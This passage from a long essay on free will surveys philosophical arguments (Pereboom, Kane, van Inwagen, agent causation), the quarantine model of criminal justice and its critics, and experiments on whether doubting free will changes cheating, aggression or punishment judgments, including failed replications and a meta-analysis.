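Planting the desire made by far the largest difference. Murray and Lombrozo call this bypassing, because it goes around the person's own way of forming desires and making decisions. Ordinary deterministic causes work through a person's thinking, so the result favors a soft-line reply to the button. The result is less relevant to Ernie, because Diana bypasses nothing in him. It may not fully apply to Plum either, since the drug made the businessman desperate to kill, whereas Plum can resist his desire.

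Many people also consider a person's history when judging whether he is responsible. Taylor and Maranges (2020), in *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, report three experiments in which a substantial number of participants denied that people who had been manipulated in the past were responsible. This counts against Frankfurt's view that only a person's state of mind around the time of the action matters. But surveys can show only how people judge, and philosophers disagree about whether those judgments are right.

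### Which intuition should give way?

The skeptic Tamler Sommers thinks Pereboom has more to prove even if the four-case argument works. According to Sommers (2009), in *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism*, the skeptic's key premise is that nobody deserves blame for an act that traces back to factors beyond their control. Its main support is that it is intuitive, but it is also intuitive that people sometimes deserve blame, and hard to believe that Hitler never did. The two beliefs can't both be true if all our actions trace back to such factors, and showing that the premise is plausible doesn't settle which to give up.

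Pereboom had used this kind of reasoning himself. Ishtiyaque Haji had argued from plausible principles that nothing anyone does in a deterministic world is morally wrong, and Pereboom replied that a conclusion this unintuitive counts against the principles. Sommers asks why the same reasoning should not apply to the conclusion that nobody deserves blame.

He suggests comparing the two beliefs by asking which is harder to give up, which fits better with our other justified beliefs, which is easier to explain away, and which does more good. Several philosophers have tried to explain away the belief in desert by its role in evolution and culture. If nobody can do the same for the skeptic's premise, that would favor the skeptic. Usefulness is a surprising test, because a false belief can be useful. The test makes more sense if, as Sommers thinks, the premise is a moral claim about when it is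 fair to blame people. He expects the skeptic to win the comparison but does not argue for this, and he adds that compatibilists must argue for the opposite result.

### Torn decisions

Someone who accepts the four-case argument could still hope that chance makes free will possible. Robert Kane has the most developed theory of this kind, and *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will* (Lemos, 2017) defends it. Kane accepts that a person's character determines most of what she does, but thinks she can still be responsible for these actions if she helped to form her character through earlier undetermined choices, which he calls self-forming actions. He hopes these choices stop the regress in Strawson's Basic Argument.

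In Kane's example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She wants to get to the meeting, but she also feels she ought to help. Kane suggests that she is making two efforts at once, one to choose to help and one to choose to go on, and that each hinders the other. The conflict might stir up chaos in her brain, which could magnify tiny quantum events until they affect the outcome. Kane claims only that a naturalistic account of free will is possible, not that he knows the brain works this way.

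Kane argues that chance need not excuse anyone. He describes an assassin who aims at the president, when nothing determines whether the assassin's arm will twitch and make him miss. If he kills the president, he is plainly responsible, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. Kane says the same of the businesswoman, whichever choice she makes.

Van Inwagen, though a libertarian himself, devised a thought experiment that makes such choices look like luck. Suppose God returns the universe to its state just before the businesswoman decides and lets it run again, and does this a thousand times. She might help in 503 of the replays and go to the meeting in 497. Her character, her reasons and her efforts up to that moment are the same every time. Which of the two she did in the real world therefore seems to be a matter of chance.

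Pereboom's *disappearing agent* objection applies to theories like Kane's, on which only earlier events cause a decision. Suppose an agent's moral and selfish motives are equally strong, and the earlier events make each option about 50 percent probable. These events do not settle which option she takes, and nothing else influences it. So neither she nor anything about her settles it, and she lacks the control that basic desert requires.

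In his 2014 book, Pereboom raises the objection against Mark Balaguer, who calls such choices *torn decisions*. Balaguer thinks a torn decision is free if it is wholly undetermined at the moment of choice, because nothing outside the person then affects which option she chooses. Pereboom answers that removing outside influences does not give her any influence of her own. We feel in control when we choose, but he points out that someone in a deterministic world could feel this too.

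Kane's reply depends on the two efforts. He thinks the businesswoman has not disappeared, because she was trying to make the choice she made and she made it for her own reasons. She settles the matter by choosing. Requiring something to settle it *before* she chooses would mean requiring her choice to be determined.

Kane is right about that demand, but the comparison with the assassin doesn't help him much. The assassin had made up his mind and was trying to do one thing. The businesswoman is more like someone who bets on both red and black at roulette. Whichever color comes up, the gambler wins a bet she meant to win, but she doesn't control which one does. Kane can reply that the wheel is outside the gambler, while both efforts belong to the businesswoman. That would make either choice hers, in the sense that it expresses something about her, but it would not explain how she could deserve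 blame for making one choice *rather than* the other.

Carl Ginet and a few other libertarians hold that free decisions have no cause. Pereboom finds that when they explain how a person controls such a decision, they use words like "making" it happen. If these words have their usual meaning, the decision has a cause; otherwise, he sees nothing in the theory that gives the person control.

### Agent causation

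Defenders of agent causation, including Thomas Reid in the 18th century and Timothy O'Connor today, try to bring back the missing agent. On this view the businesswoman herself, not her wish to help, causes her decision, so Pereboom accepts that she would settle it. He objects that her decision must at some point change the physical world, starting with her brain, and that the physical world follows laws.

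If the laws of nature are deterministic, the earlier state of the world fixes how the matter in a person's brain will move. Her free decisions would have to agree with the laws every time, although nothing made them do so. Pereboom thinks that would be too great a coincidence to believe.

Pereboom argues that the same problem arises even if the laws are indeterministic. Suppose the laws give the brain events necessary for each action in a large class a probability of 0.32. Over 10,000 opportunities for such actions, we should expect these events to occur about 3,200 times. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.32 × 0.68), or about 47, so the total should fall between about 3,109 and 3,291 in 95 percent of such sets of 10,000.

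According to the theory, however, people themselves settle whether these events occur, and they are free to act 2,000 times or 6,000 times. If they stay close to 3,200, that agreement needs an explanation. If, for illustration, every frequency from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely, the chance of landing in the expected range would be about 1.8 percent. Frequencies also have to match for actions with a probability of 0.5, 0.99 or any other value, and the expected range is never more than about 2 percentage points wide. The chance of agreement in ten independent classes of action would be less than one in 10¹⁷.

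A defender of agent causation could deny that the frequencies agree. She would then predict that brains break the laws of physics whenever people choose freely, and nobody has found evidence of this.

Her better reply is that the agreement is no coincidence. The probability of 0.32 might measure how strongly people's reasons incline them to cause that action. If a man is inclined to order fish about a third of the time, it is no surprise that he orders it at about a third of his meals. O'Connor and Randolph Clarke have both tried to fit agent causation into a world of probabilistic laws.

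This reply weakens Pereboom's objection but brings back van Inwagen's replay problem. If we replayed one of these choices a thousand times, the person would act in about 320 replays and not in the other 680, just as she would if she had no special power. It is then unclear how being the cause gives her more control over whether she acts. Van Inwagen concluded that agent causation does not solve the problem. A defender can insist that she settles whether she acts in each replay, and Pereboom is not in a good position to disagree, since he has granted that agent causes settle things.

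### Whether the list is complete

If every option fails, nobody has free will, whether or not determinism is true. The list of possible causes seems complete. A decision either has no cause or is caused by an event, a person or some combination, and any events involved either determine the decision or leave it open.

Pereboom argues by elimination, but each position he rejects covers many possible theories, and he has answered only those that philosophers have proposed. Against compatibilism he has a general argument, since he can adapt the four cases to any new condition, but it depends on readers continuing to excuse Plum. Van Inwagen rejects the argument by elimination. He agrees that free will is incompatible with determinism and admits that he cannot explain how it could exist without determinism either. He calls free will a mystery but believes in it because he is more certain that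 people are sometimes to blame than that every argument against free will is sound. His position is consistent, because his inability to explain how free will is possible does not prove that it is impossible.

An argument by elimination is also less certain than each of its steps. Suppose someone considers Pereboom's cases against compatibilism, theories like Kane's, and agent causation, and is 80 percent confident that each one succeeds. If these judgments are independent, she should be only about 51 percent confident that all three succeed. That is a weak basis for saying that nobody deserves blame, though it may be enough for skeptics who put the burden of proof on those who want to make people suffer on the grounds that they deserve it.

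## Morality and punishment without desert, from 2001

In *An Essay on Free Will*, Peter van Inwagen argued that nobody can consistently call an act shoddy and deny that the person who did it was morally responsible. He knew a philosopher who had written a paper denying moral responsibility, yet said "That was a shoddy thing to do!" after someone stole some of his books. Caruso's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many similar charges against free will skeptics, including one from W. T. Stace, a compatibilist who was certain that there could be no morality without free will.

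Critics argue that free will skeptics lose morality along with blame. Since Pereboom published *Living without Free Will* in 2001, he and other skeptics have tried to show that they can keep morality, and that a society without belief in desert could still deal with crime.

### Bad, wrong and blameworthy

The owner of the books might be making any of three judgments. The theft was *bad* if it would have been better had it not happened. It was *wrong* if the thief had an obligation not to do it. The thief is *blameworthy*, in the sense that skeptics deny, if he deserves blame just because he knowingly did wrong.

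Badness does not depend on free will. If a degenerative brain disease turns a man into a serial killer, we may excuse him completely, but his killings are still terrible. Waller points out that a Calvinist can measure acts against God's law while rejecting all moral responsibility, and a utilitarian can measure them by the suffering they cause. Calling a theft "shoddy" also implies something about the thief, perhaps that he is inconsiderate. Skeptics can accept this because they agree that actions can express a person's character. In his 2026 book, Caruso develops a virtue ethics for people who do not believe in free will.

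So the philosopher was consistent, as long as he did not mean that the thief deserved to suffer. Van Inwagen would have had a better case if the philosopher had called the theft wrong.

### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Kant argued that if the moral law commands us to do something, we must be able to do it. Philosophers shorten this to "ought implies can". Combined with the consequence argument, the principle seems to imply that no one ever does wrong.

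1. The thief did wrong only if he ought to have left the books alone.
2. If he ought to have left them alone, he could have done so.
3. If determinism is true, he could not have done so.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, he did nothing wrong.

The same reasoning applies to murder. Pereboom cannot simply deny step 3, because he finds the consequence argument attractive and thinks determinism may be true.

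Waller denies step 2. He thinks philosophers who took moral responsibility for granted invented the principle. Suppose Tom promises to meet a friend at six, then stays at home until it is too late to get there on time. It is natural to say that he still ought to be there at six, even though he can't. A defender of the principle will answer that Tom ought to have left earlier, when he still could.

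Several teams have tested whether ordinary people accept the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that people ascribe obligations regardless of whether anyone can fulfill them, but that judgments of blame depend heavily on ability. This is close to what the skeptic wants, since it suggests that blame requires an ability that obligation does not. But in an experiment by Vladimir Chituc and colleagues (2016), most participants judged that a man ought to keep a promise he could no longer keep only when he was to blame for being unable to. If their answers depended on blame, people who gave up blaming might also give up such judgments of obligation.

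Pereboom accepts the principle but distinguishes two uses of "ought". It can express a demand, which is pointless if the person cannot comply, or a recommendation. When the owner tells the thief, "You ought not to steal books", he may mean that stealing them is bad and that he recommends not doing it again. This requires only that, for all anyone knows, the thief may come to want to leave books alone. The recommendation may help bring that about.

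This works well for the future. Looking back, the owner can say it would have been better if the thief had not taken the books, and Pereboom thinks the owner can still call the theft wrong. But most people who say "you ought not to have done that" mean that the other person had an obligation not to do it, and Pereboom has to give up that meaning if determinism is true.

Dana Nelkin, in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, argues that Pereboom may have to give up moral obligation even if determinism is false. Pereboom holds that chance adds nothing to a person's control over what she does. If "ought" implies "can", and "can" means having control, then nobody has obligations in an indeterministic world either.

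Nelkin then asks what would happen to rights if nobody had any duties. Anna's right not to be hit seems to imply that others have a duty not to hit her, so it is unclear how she could have the right without that duty. Rights might survive if the absence of duties is only a contingent fact about our world. For example, the last person on earth would presumably keep her right to life, because anyone who did turn up would have a duty not to kill her.

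Pereboom could also count violations of rights among the bad consequences that we should try to reduce. But it might then be better to violate one person's rights to protect those of two others. Nelkin borrows a comparison from Philippa Foot, in which shouting always breaks the rule "don't shout" but might sometimes be the best way to follow the rule "see to it that there is no shouting." How Pereboom treats rights matters because he bases his account of criminal justice on the right of self-defense.

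### Why retributivism loses its justification

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it, whether or not the punishment does any further good. If nobody has basic desert, this view fails, and much of the law would lose part of its justification. The Model Penal Code, which has shaped the criminal codes of many American states, requires sentences to be proportionate to the offender's blameworthiness and allows judges to pursue rehabilitation and deterrence only within those limits. Caruso and colleagues quote the US Supreme Court's statement that a deterministic view of human conduct is inconsistent with the principles underlying the criminal justice system.

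Caruso (2023) argues in *Rejecting Retributivism* that the skeptics' point about the burden of proof applies even to people who doubt free will skepticism. Someone who thinks that people probably have free will still should not lock them up merely because they deserve it, since the harm is too serious to inflict on a justification that may well be unsound. Skeptics must meet the same standard, because any alternative that involves detention also harms people.

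Pereboom (2021), in *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, adds two objections to retributive punishment that do not depend on free will. If the state should give people what they deserve, it seems to have as much reason to pay for rewarding the virtuous as for punishing criminals, but hardly anyone thinks rewarding virtue is its job. He also suspects that retributive feelings come from a desire for revenge, and he thinks this desire justifies harming people no better than sadism does. Shaun Nichols replies that most of morality, including our horror of killing, comes from emotions that nobody reasoned their way into. This weakens the point about revenge, but Nichols agrees with Pereboom that retribution cannot justify anything as severe as imprisonment.

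### The quarantine model

Punishing people to deter others, as Jeremy Bentham recommended, would use prisoners as a means to other people's safety. It could also justify extreme sentences, or even framing an innocent person, if that prevented enough crime. A retributivist who favors deterrence can at least say that the guilty deserve their punishment. Free will skeptics can't say this, so Pereboom starts from self-defense, which nearly everyone accepts.

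If an intruder comes into your house at night to kill you, you may knock him out with a golf club when nothing less will stop him. But if he trips over your children's train set and you tie him up, you may no longer hit him, because self-defense permits only the least harm that you reasonably think will protect you. Pereboom argues that a criminal in custody is like the intruder after you have tied him up. The state may keep him away from people he would hurt, but self-defense gives it no right to make him suffer.

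We may detain someone on these grounds even if he isn't responsible for the danger. If a child caught a deadly contagious virus before she was born, we may still quarantine her. Pereboom concludes that we may detain dangerous criminals for the same reason and with the same limits. We don't quarantine people for a cold, so a moderately dangerous criminal should face something milder than detention. And since we try to cure people in quarantine, we should try to rehabilitate people in detention and prepare them for release.

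Caruso places this model within a theory of public health, whose main task is to prevent disease and which uses quarantine only when prevention has failed. He argues that the state should likewise focus on the causes of crime, such as poverty, abuse, homelessness, addiction and untreated mental illness, and detain people only when no less restrictive measure would protect the public. He adds that many of these conditions are unjust in themselves, so the state would have reason to change them even if they did not cause crime.

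Under this model, the state would detain a serial killer for as long as he remained a serious threat. It would offer him therapy and education and release him if he became safe. If he never did, he could spend his life in detention, but the staff would have no reason to make that life more miserable than safety required.

Stopping a shoplifter from stealing again takes much less, and an ankle monitor might be enough. But few shoplifters get caught, and the prospect of a monitor might not deter others. Pereboom therefore allows the state to go somewhat beyond what would stop the offender herself if this deters many more people or costs much less, as long as she can still live a reasonably flourishing life. It could impose a substantial fine, for example, and a few months in prison if she refused to pay.

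Fining the shoplifter is a way of using that person to influence others, which was the objection to Bentham. Pereboom replies with an example in which Alice and Bob tear down part of a garden fence and trample the plants behind it. Even if they do not deserve to suffer, it seems fair to make them rebuild the fence rather than ask innocent neighbors to help. He argues that offenders collectively make an expensive justice system necessary, so they can owe society some compensation. But Nelkin had already pointed out that Pereboom seems unable to rely on wrongdoers' obligations if determinism is true. He could instead make the weaker claim that it is better for offenders to bear the cost than for other people to.

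Caruso describes his own version as entirely nonpunitive and thinks it needs no such additions. Pereboom doubts this because of crimes such as embezzlement and market manipulation. The people who commit them are often rich and well educated, so reducing poverty will not stop them, and losing a trading license may not be enough to deter them.

### Detaining people who have done nothing

We quarantine people because they are dangerous, not because they have done anything wrong. Michael Corrado, John Lemos and Saul Smilansky object that the quarantine model would therefore let the state detain people who have committed no crime.

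Pereboom first answers that predictions of violence are unreliable and that testing people's brains would invade their liberty. Suppose, for example, that 100 out of 10,000 people will commit a serious violent crime, and that a test correctly classifies 95 percent of those who will and 95 percent of those who won't. It will flag 95 of the 100, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so about 84 percent of the people it flags will be harmless.

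Better tests would weaken this answer. Pereboom cites research by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues (2002) on 442 men in New Zealand. Among those who had suffered severe abuse as children and had a certain variant of a gene that affects brain chemistry, 85 percent developed some form of antisocial behavior. That finding would not justify detaining anyone, because only 33 of the men had suffered severe abuse, not all of them had the variant, and antisocial behavior is not always violent. But a future test might predict murder as accurately.

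Pereboom accepts detaining some people before they commit a crime. He thinks the state may detain a man for a week if someone has secretly given him a drug that will almost certainly make him commit a crime within that week. For people who can respond to reasons, he favors Corrado's rule that the state must first show that the person currently intends to cause harm.

Pereboom's example is Prosenjit Poddar, who told his therapist at the University of California that he wanted to kill a young woman, Tanya Tarasoff. The therapist tried to have Poddar detained, but a supervisor overruled the decision, and Poddar killed Tarasoff. The Supreme Court of California later held that the therapist and the university should have warned her. Pereboom thinks the state should have detained Poddar instead of leaving Tarasoff to protect herself.

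Corrado's rule deals with the worst cases, but it does not follow from the comparison with disease, because we quarantine carriers who intend no harm. Pereboom needs another reason not to detain dangerous people until they form an intention to do harm. The right to liberty may be one, since a person who can respond to reasons may still decide not to hurt anybody. But this gives special importance to the same capacities that compatibilists think make people responsible.

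### Whether decent prisons would deter anyone

Smilansky introduced his best-known objection in *Hard Determinism and Punishment* (2011). If nobody deserves to be in prison, every prisoner is like an innocent person whom the state locks up for the benefit of others. We would owe such a person generous compensation. Smilansky calls imprisonment with this compensation "funishment" and compares it to a stay in a five-star hotel. If the compensation fully made up for the loss of liberty, the threat of prison would deter nobody, and some people might even commit crimes to get in.

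Neil Levy and Pereboom replied that prisoners need only decent conditions and real help in returning to society. Smilansky answered that a two-star hotel would not deter people enough either. Pereboom points to Norway, where prisons are about that comfortable and rates of crime and reoffending are much lower than in the United States, though he admits that the reasons are complicated. Norway shows that comfortable prisons can exist alongside low crime, but it does not test funishment, because it does not try to compensate its prisoners for everything they lose.

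Smilansky also asks about people who kill a relative for an inheritance and would never kill again. They are no longer dangerous, so quarantine doesn't justify holding them. Pereboom would take away the money and perhaps impose a limited prison term. Many people will find that far too lenient for murder. Pereboom can attribute this reaction to the belief in desert that he rejects, but he still has to show that such penalties would deter killers who expect to escape detection.

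In *Deontology and Deterrence for Free Will Deniers*, Vilhauer argues that even quarantine depends on deterrence. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, some commentators suggested paying people a substantial sum to stay in quarantine, but high enough payments might have led very poor people to expose themselves to the virus. Quarantine works only if people do not want to enter it, and fear of the disease usually ensures this. Prison has no such separate deterrent, so skeptics must explain what entitles the state to keep it unpleasant enough that people want to avoid it.

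Vilhauer's own explanation uses a social contract. He asks what system of punishment people would rationally agree to under fair conditions. This follows Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing who they would be in it. Someone who might turn out to be a victim or a prisoner would presumably accept prisons that deter crime, but not cruel ones. Vilhauer thinks people deserve to have their rational consent respected because they are persons, not because of anything they have done, so a free will skeptic can accept this claim.

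Pereboom has a simpler reply, which is that it can be fair for someone to bear a loss he does not deserve. If you break your aunt's vase without being careless, you should probably replace it, although you do not deserve the expense. Similarly, if a dangerous man or his possible victims must lose something, it may be fairer for more of the loss to fall on him, and then the state would not owe him full compensation. This answers Smilansky if full compensation is what makes prison attractive, but it leaves open how much prisoners should have to bear.

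### Desert as a limit on punishment

Belief in desert can also protect people, because it implies that the innocent should not suffer and that the guilty should not suffer more than they deserve. Smilansky (2024), in *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, calls the link between punishment and individual responsibility one of humanity's greatest achievements. He fears that skeptics would weaken it, since they think everyone is innocent in the sense that matters most. He worries most that courts would gradually lower their standards for prosecution and conviction.

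Suppose that accepting weaker evidence would let courts detain ten more violent men for every additional harmless man they detain by mistake. A retributivist can object that the harmless man does not deserve to be detained. A skeptic cannot distinguish him this way, because she thinks none of the eleven deserves it, but she can object that self-defense gives the state no right to detain someone who threatens nobody. She still has to say how much evidence is enough, because courts never know for certain who is dangerous and self-defense allows people to act on reasonable beliefs.

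The same problem affects the length of detention. Caruso requires the state to use the least restrictive measure, so the limit on a sentence depends on how dangerous the offender is. If a man has committed one minor assault but is very likely to kill someone, the rule could allow the state to hold him for decades, whereas a retributivist would release him after a few months.

Daniel Dennett thinks we can keep desert as a limit on punishment without believing in basic desert. In *Just Deserts* (2021), Dennett and Caruso debate whether anyone truly deserves punishment. Dennett argues that people are responsible if they have enough self-control, even though they were not responsible for acquiring it. Caruso denies that such self-control is enough for anyone to deserve to suffer.

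Dennett compares criminal penalties to penalties in sport. A basketball player who commits a foul deserves the penalty, but only because the game works better with that rule. Similarly, a society needs laws with known penalties, and people who break them deserve those penalties because the system as a whole does good. Under such a system, a court may not punish someone who has broken no law, or exceed the penalty the law sets.

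Pereboom sees little here that he and Caruso need to reject. They can agree that an insider trader deserves to lose his license in the way that a player deserves a penalty. Dennett, like them, thinks that much American punishment is unjust. They still disagree with him about whether courts should keep justifying punishment by desert, and whether violence is like breaking the rules of a game. Pereboom thinks the state should detain violent people because they are dangerous, not as a penalty for breaking a rule.

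Under Dennett's rules, the state would have to release prisoners by a set date, which quarantine does not require. Skeptics who worry about indefinite detention could adopt such rules without believing in basic desert. But the protection depends on the reasons for the rules. A government could lengthen sentences if that reduced crime, just as a league can increase the penalty for a foul if that improves the game.

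Basic desert would be a firmer limit, but Smilansky does not believe in it either and can offer only the illusion of it. It is also unclear how well the illusion protects anyone. Caruso points out that wrongful convictions, particularly of Black and Latino men, are common in parts of the United States where belief in retribution is strong. Pereboom concedes that the belief might still prevent some wrongful convictions there.

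Caruso argues in his 2026 book that belief in free will often supports harmful ideas about blame and desert, and that giving up this belief would make justice more humane. Smilansky's reply to such optimism is that no society has ever tried to live without holding people responsible, so nobody knows whether other safeguards would work.

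## Experiments on doubting free will, from 2008

Since 2008, psychologists have run experiments to test the worry that people who stop believing in free will behave worse. Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that if skepticism about free will became widespread, "the very pillars of morality could be shaken". Psychologists cannot experiment on a whole society, so they try to weaken individual people's belief in free will for an hour and observe how they behave.

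A student who doubts free will might cheat because she thinks her genes and upbringing have already settled whether she will. A free will skeptic can correct this mistake, which is fatalism. But she might also cheat because she thinks nobody could justly blame her afterwards. The skeptic can reply only that cheating is still bad, and that other people may still ask for her reasons and protect themselves against her.

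### Two experiments on cheating

Vohs and Schooler reported the first experiments on doubting free will in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008). They gave 30 undergraduates one of two passages from a book by the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Francis Crick. In one, Crick claimed that most scientists now see free will as an illusion, a side effect of how the mind is built. The other was about consciousness and did not mention free will.

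The students then did 20 sums in their heads, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The experimenter told them that a fault would make the computer show each answer while they were still working, unless they pressed the space bar. She said that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but asked them to solve the problems honestly. The computer secretly counted the presses. Students who had read Crick's attack on free will let the answer appear 14.0 times on average, and the others 9.7 times. The first group also scored lower on a questionnaire about belief in free will, and students with weaker belief tended to cheat more.

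Doing nothing counted as cheating in this task, so the passage may have made students passive rather than dishonest. For their second experiment, Vohs and Schooler therefore chose a task in which cheating took effort. They divided 122 students into five groups. One group spent a minute on each of 15 statements against free will, such as the claim that people are biological computers programmed by their environment. Another group read statements in favor of free will, and a third read neutral facts, such as how many countries grow sugar beets.

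These three groups then worked on 15 problems from a graduate admissions test, for a dollar per correct answer. The experimenter pretended to remember a meeting, told the students to mark their own answers, shred the sheets and pay themselves from an envelope of coins, and left. Students in the other two groups could not cheat, because the experimenter marked their work. One of these two groups had also read the statements against free will, to check whether reading them made people better at the problems.

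Students who had read against free will and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups, which did not differ from one another. Reading in favor of free will did not make students more honest than reading about an unrelated topic, sugar beets. Vohs and Schooler knew only the total taken in each session of two to five students, so one or two students cheating per session could have produced the result.

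The statistical evidence from this experiment was also weaker than the published article suggested. According to the article, if the statements had no effect, differences this large among the five groups would arise less than 1 percent of the time. In a corrected manuscript on Vohs's university website, the figure is 6.8 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. When the students who read statements against free will and paid themselves are compared with everyone else, the difference is still significant, at 1 percent.

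Vohs and Schooler warned readers not to make too much of such minor misdeeds, and noted that doubting free will might also make people more compassionate. But they added that if such messages do make people less ethical, finding ways of "insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative".

### Aggression and helping

Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall (2009), in *Prosocial benefits of feeling free*, tested whether doubting free will also increases aggression. Participants who had read statements against free will served more hot salsa than other participants did to someone they knew disliked spicy food. Psychologists often use hot sauce to measure aggression because it lets people hurt someone without doing lasting harm, but serving it is very different from ordinary violence.

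In two other studies, Baumeister and his colleagues linked disbelief in free will to less willingness to help. FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by the psychologist Oliver Genschow in 2023. He confirmed that people who believe more strongly in free will are more willing to help, but found that belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, was a better predictor. The entry lists no replication of the salsa experiment.

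### Failed replications

The cheating studies became famous, and critics of incompatibilism used them against it. Jerry Coyne complained about this in *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating* (2013), on the website Why Evolution Is True, and reported that an attempt to repeat the result had failed. In 2015 Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the first experiment as part of a project to replicate 100 psychology studies, and found that reading arguments against free will had no effect on cheating. *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) used statements like those in the second experiment and found no effect on moral behavior, blame or punishment.

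*Many Labs 5* (2020) tested whether Embley and her colleagues had failed to reproduce the original result because their text was hard to understand and their questionnaire unreliable. It randomly gave some of its 621 participants a close copy of the first experiment, and others a revised version with an easier text and a better questionnaire. The revisions made no difference. In the two versions combined, people who had read a text arguing against free will cheated 0.08 standard deviations more than the rest (95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.22), compared with about 0.88 in the original experiment.

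The texts also failed to change the 621 participants' beliefs about free will, so the experiment could not show how such a change would affect cheating. But participants who expressed less belief in free will were no more likely to cheat than the others.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard, Neil Levy and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* in the same year. In their first study, the statements against free will did not lower belief in it. In the next two, Crick's passage changed neither belief nor cheating. When they then showed the statements for longer, belief fell slightly among the 804 people whose answers they analyzed.

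Their fifth study combined these statements with a chance to cheat. They recruited 1,040 Americans online and analyzed the results of 982, after excluding people who had dropped out, failed an attention check or taken a similar study before. The participants answered 15 test questions on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores, knowing that the top ten would each win $10. Those who had read statements against free will scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on belief in it than the others. They reported an average of 9.88 correct answers, compared with 10.11 for the others, so they don't seem to have cheated more.

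### A meta-analysis of 145 experiments

In 2022 Genschow, Schooler and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They collected 145 experiments in which researchers had tried to change people's belief in free will, 95 of which had never appeared in a journal or book. The effect sizes in the table are differences, in standard deviations, between people who had read or watched something against free will and people who had not.

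| Outcome | Experiments | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Effect after correction for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.31 or −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.13 or 0.06 |
| Antisocial behavior | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

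The texts and videos weaken belief in free will slightly. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one given the material against free will would have the weaker belief about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the material had no effect.

The effect on antisocial behavior looks just as large before the correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. A small experiment gives an imprecise estimate, so it reaches statistical significance only if the effect it finds is large. If small experiments with weaker results go unpublished, the published ones will exaggerate the effect. Genschow and colleagues found this pattern in the experiments on antisocial behavior, where small experiments tended to show effects and large ones did not. They fitted a line through the results to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would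 find. They did this in two ways, which is why some rows have two figures, and both gave zero for antisocial behavior.

The effect on antisocial behavior averaged 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones, where it was not significant. Belief in free will fell significantly even in the unpublished experiments.

Genschow and colleagues also examined 49 significant results on outcomes including punishment, conformity and the feeling that life has meaning. If an effect is real, experiments should often produce p-values far below the 5 percent threshold, whereas chance alone spreads significant p-values evenly below it. The 49 p-values were spread almost evenly. They found weak evidence that at least one of the effects was real, but it disappeared when they removed the strongest result.

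They did not rule out that doubting free will affects behavior. Their corrections to the results on cheating and punishment rest on only a few experiments, and for some outcomes, such as gratitude, they had too few experiments to attempt a correction. A real effect could also be too small for these methods to detect. If, for example, lowering someone's belief in free will by one standard deviation made her cheat 0.3 standard deviations more, a text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would increase cheating by only about 0.09 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. Nadelhoffer's largest study had 491 in each.

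### Sentencing a reformed killer

Doubting free will may weaken the desire for retribution, an effect skeptics would welcome. In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) gave 46 students either Crick's passage against free will or a neutral one. The students then imagined being jurors sentencing a man who had beaten someone to death. He would first spend two years in treatment almost certain to reform him, and both prosecution and defense agreed that holding him longer would deter nobody, so the only reason left to imprison him afterwards was that he deserved it.

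The students chose among seven options, ranging from no prison after the treatment to life without parole. Those who had read the neutral passage chose about ten years on average, and those who had read Crick's attack on free will chose about five.

Halving a prison sentence is a large effect, but five years is still a long time to imprison someone who threatens nobody, and a free will skeptic would see no justification for any of it. Crick's passage seems to have made the students more lenient without making them give up the idea of desert.

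In another experiment, 88 students read articles either about brain research, with no mention of free will, or about unrelated science. Those who had read about the brain recommended shorter sentences, but they still rated the killer's blameworthiness at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.0 for the others. Shariff and colleagues also questioned students at the beginning and end of a ten-week neuroscience course. These students became more lenient. Geography students also became slightly more lenient, though not significantly, and the difference between the two courses was well within what chance would produce, so this is not good evidence of a lasting effect.

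The meta-analysis makes these results look less reliable. Shariff's two reading experiments showed effects of about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations, but the average across all nine experiments on punishment in the meta-analysis was 0.15 and not significantly different from zero. In a separate experiment, Genschow and colleagues gave professional judges a text arguing against free will, which weakened their belief in free will but did not change their judgments.

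Better evidence supports a correlation between belief in free will and support for retribution. When Shariff and colleagues surveyed 244 Americans, those who believed more strongly in free will supported retribution more, even after allowing for politics, religion and education. They did not give more support to punishment for the sake of its good effects. Other researchers have since confirmed the link with retribution, but it does not show that belief in free will makes people want retribution. Cory Clark, one of Shariff's co-authors, has argued that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible. Lam and Yeung (2025), in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, report that attempts to replicate her findings have given inconsistent results.

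### What participants mean by free will

All these experiments assume that participants understand "free will" roughly as the experimenters do. Lam and Yeung reviewed 36 studies of what ordinary people mean by it, with 10,176 participants from countries including the United States, India, Turkey and Germany. They conclude that people, especially educated Americans, mainly mean the ability to choose in line with their own goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The studies did not settle whether people also think free will requires a soul, or that determinism would rule it out.

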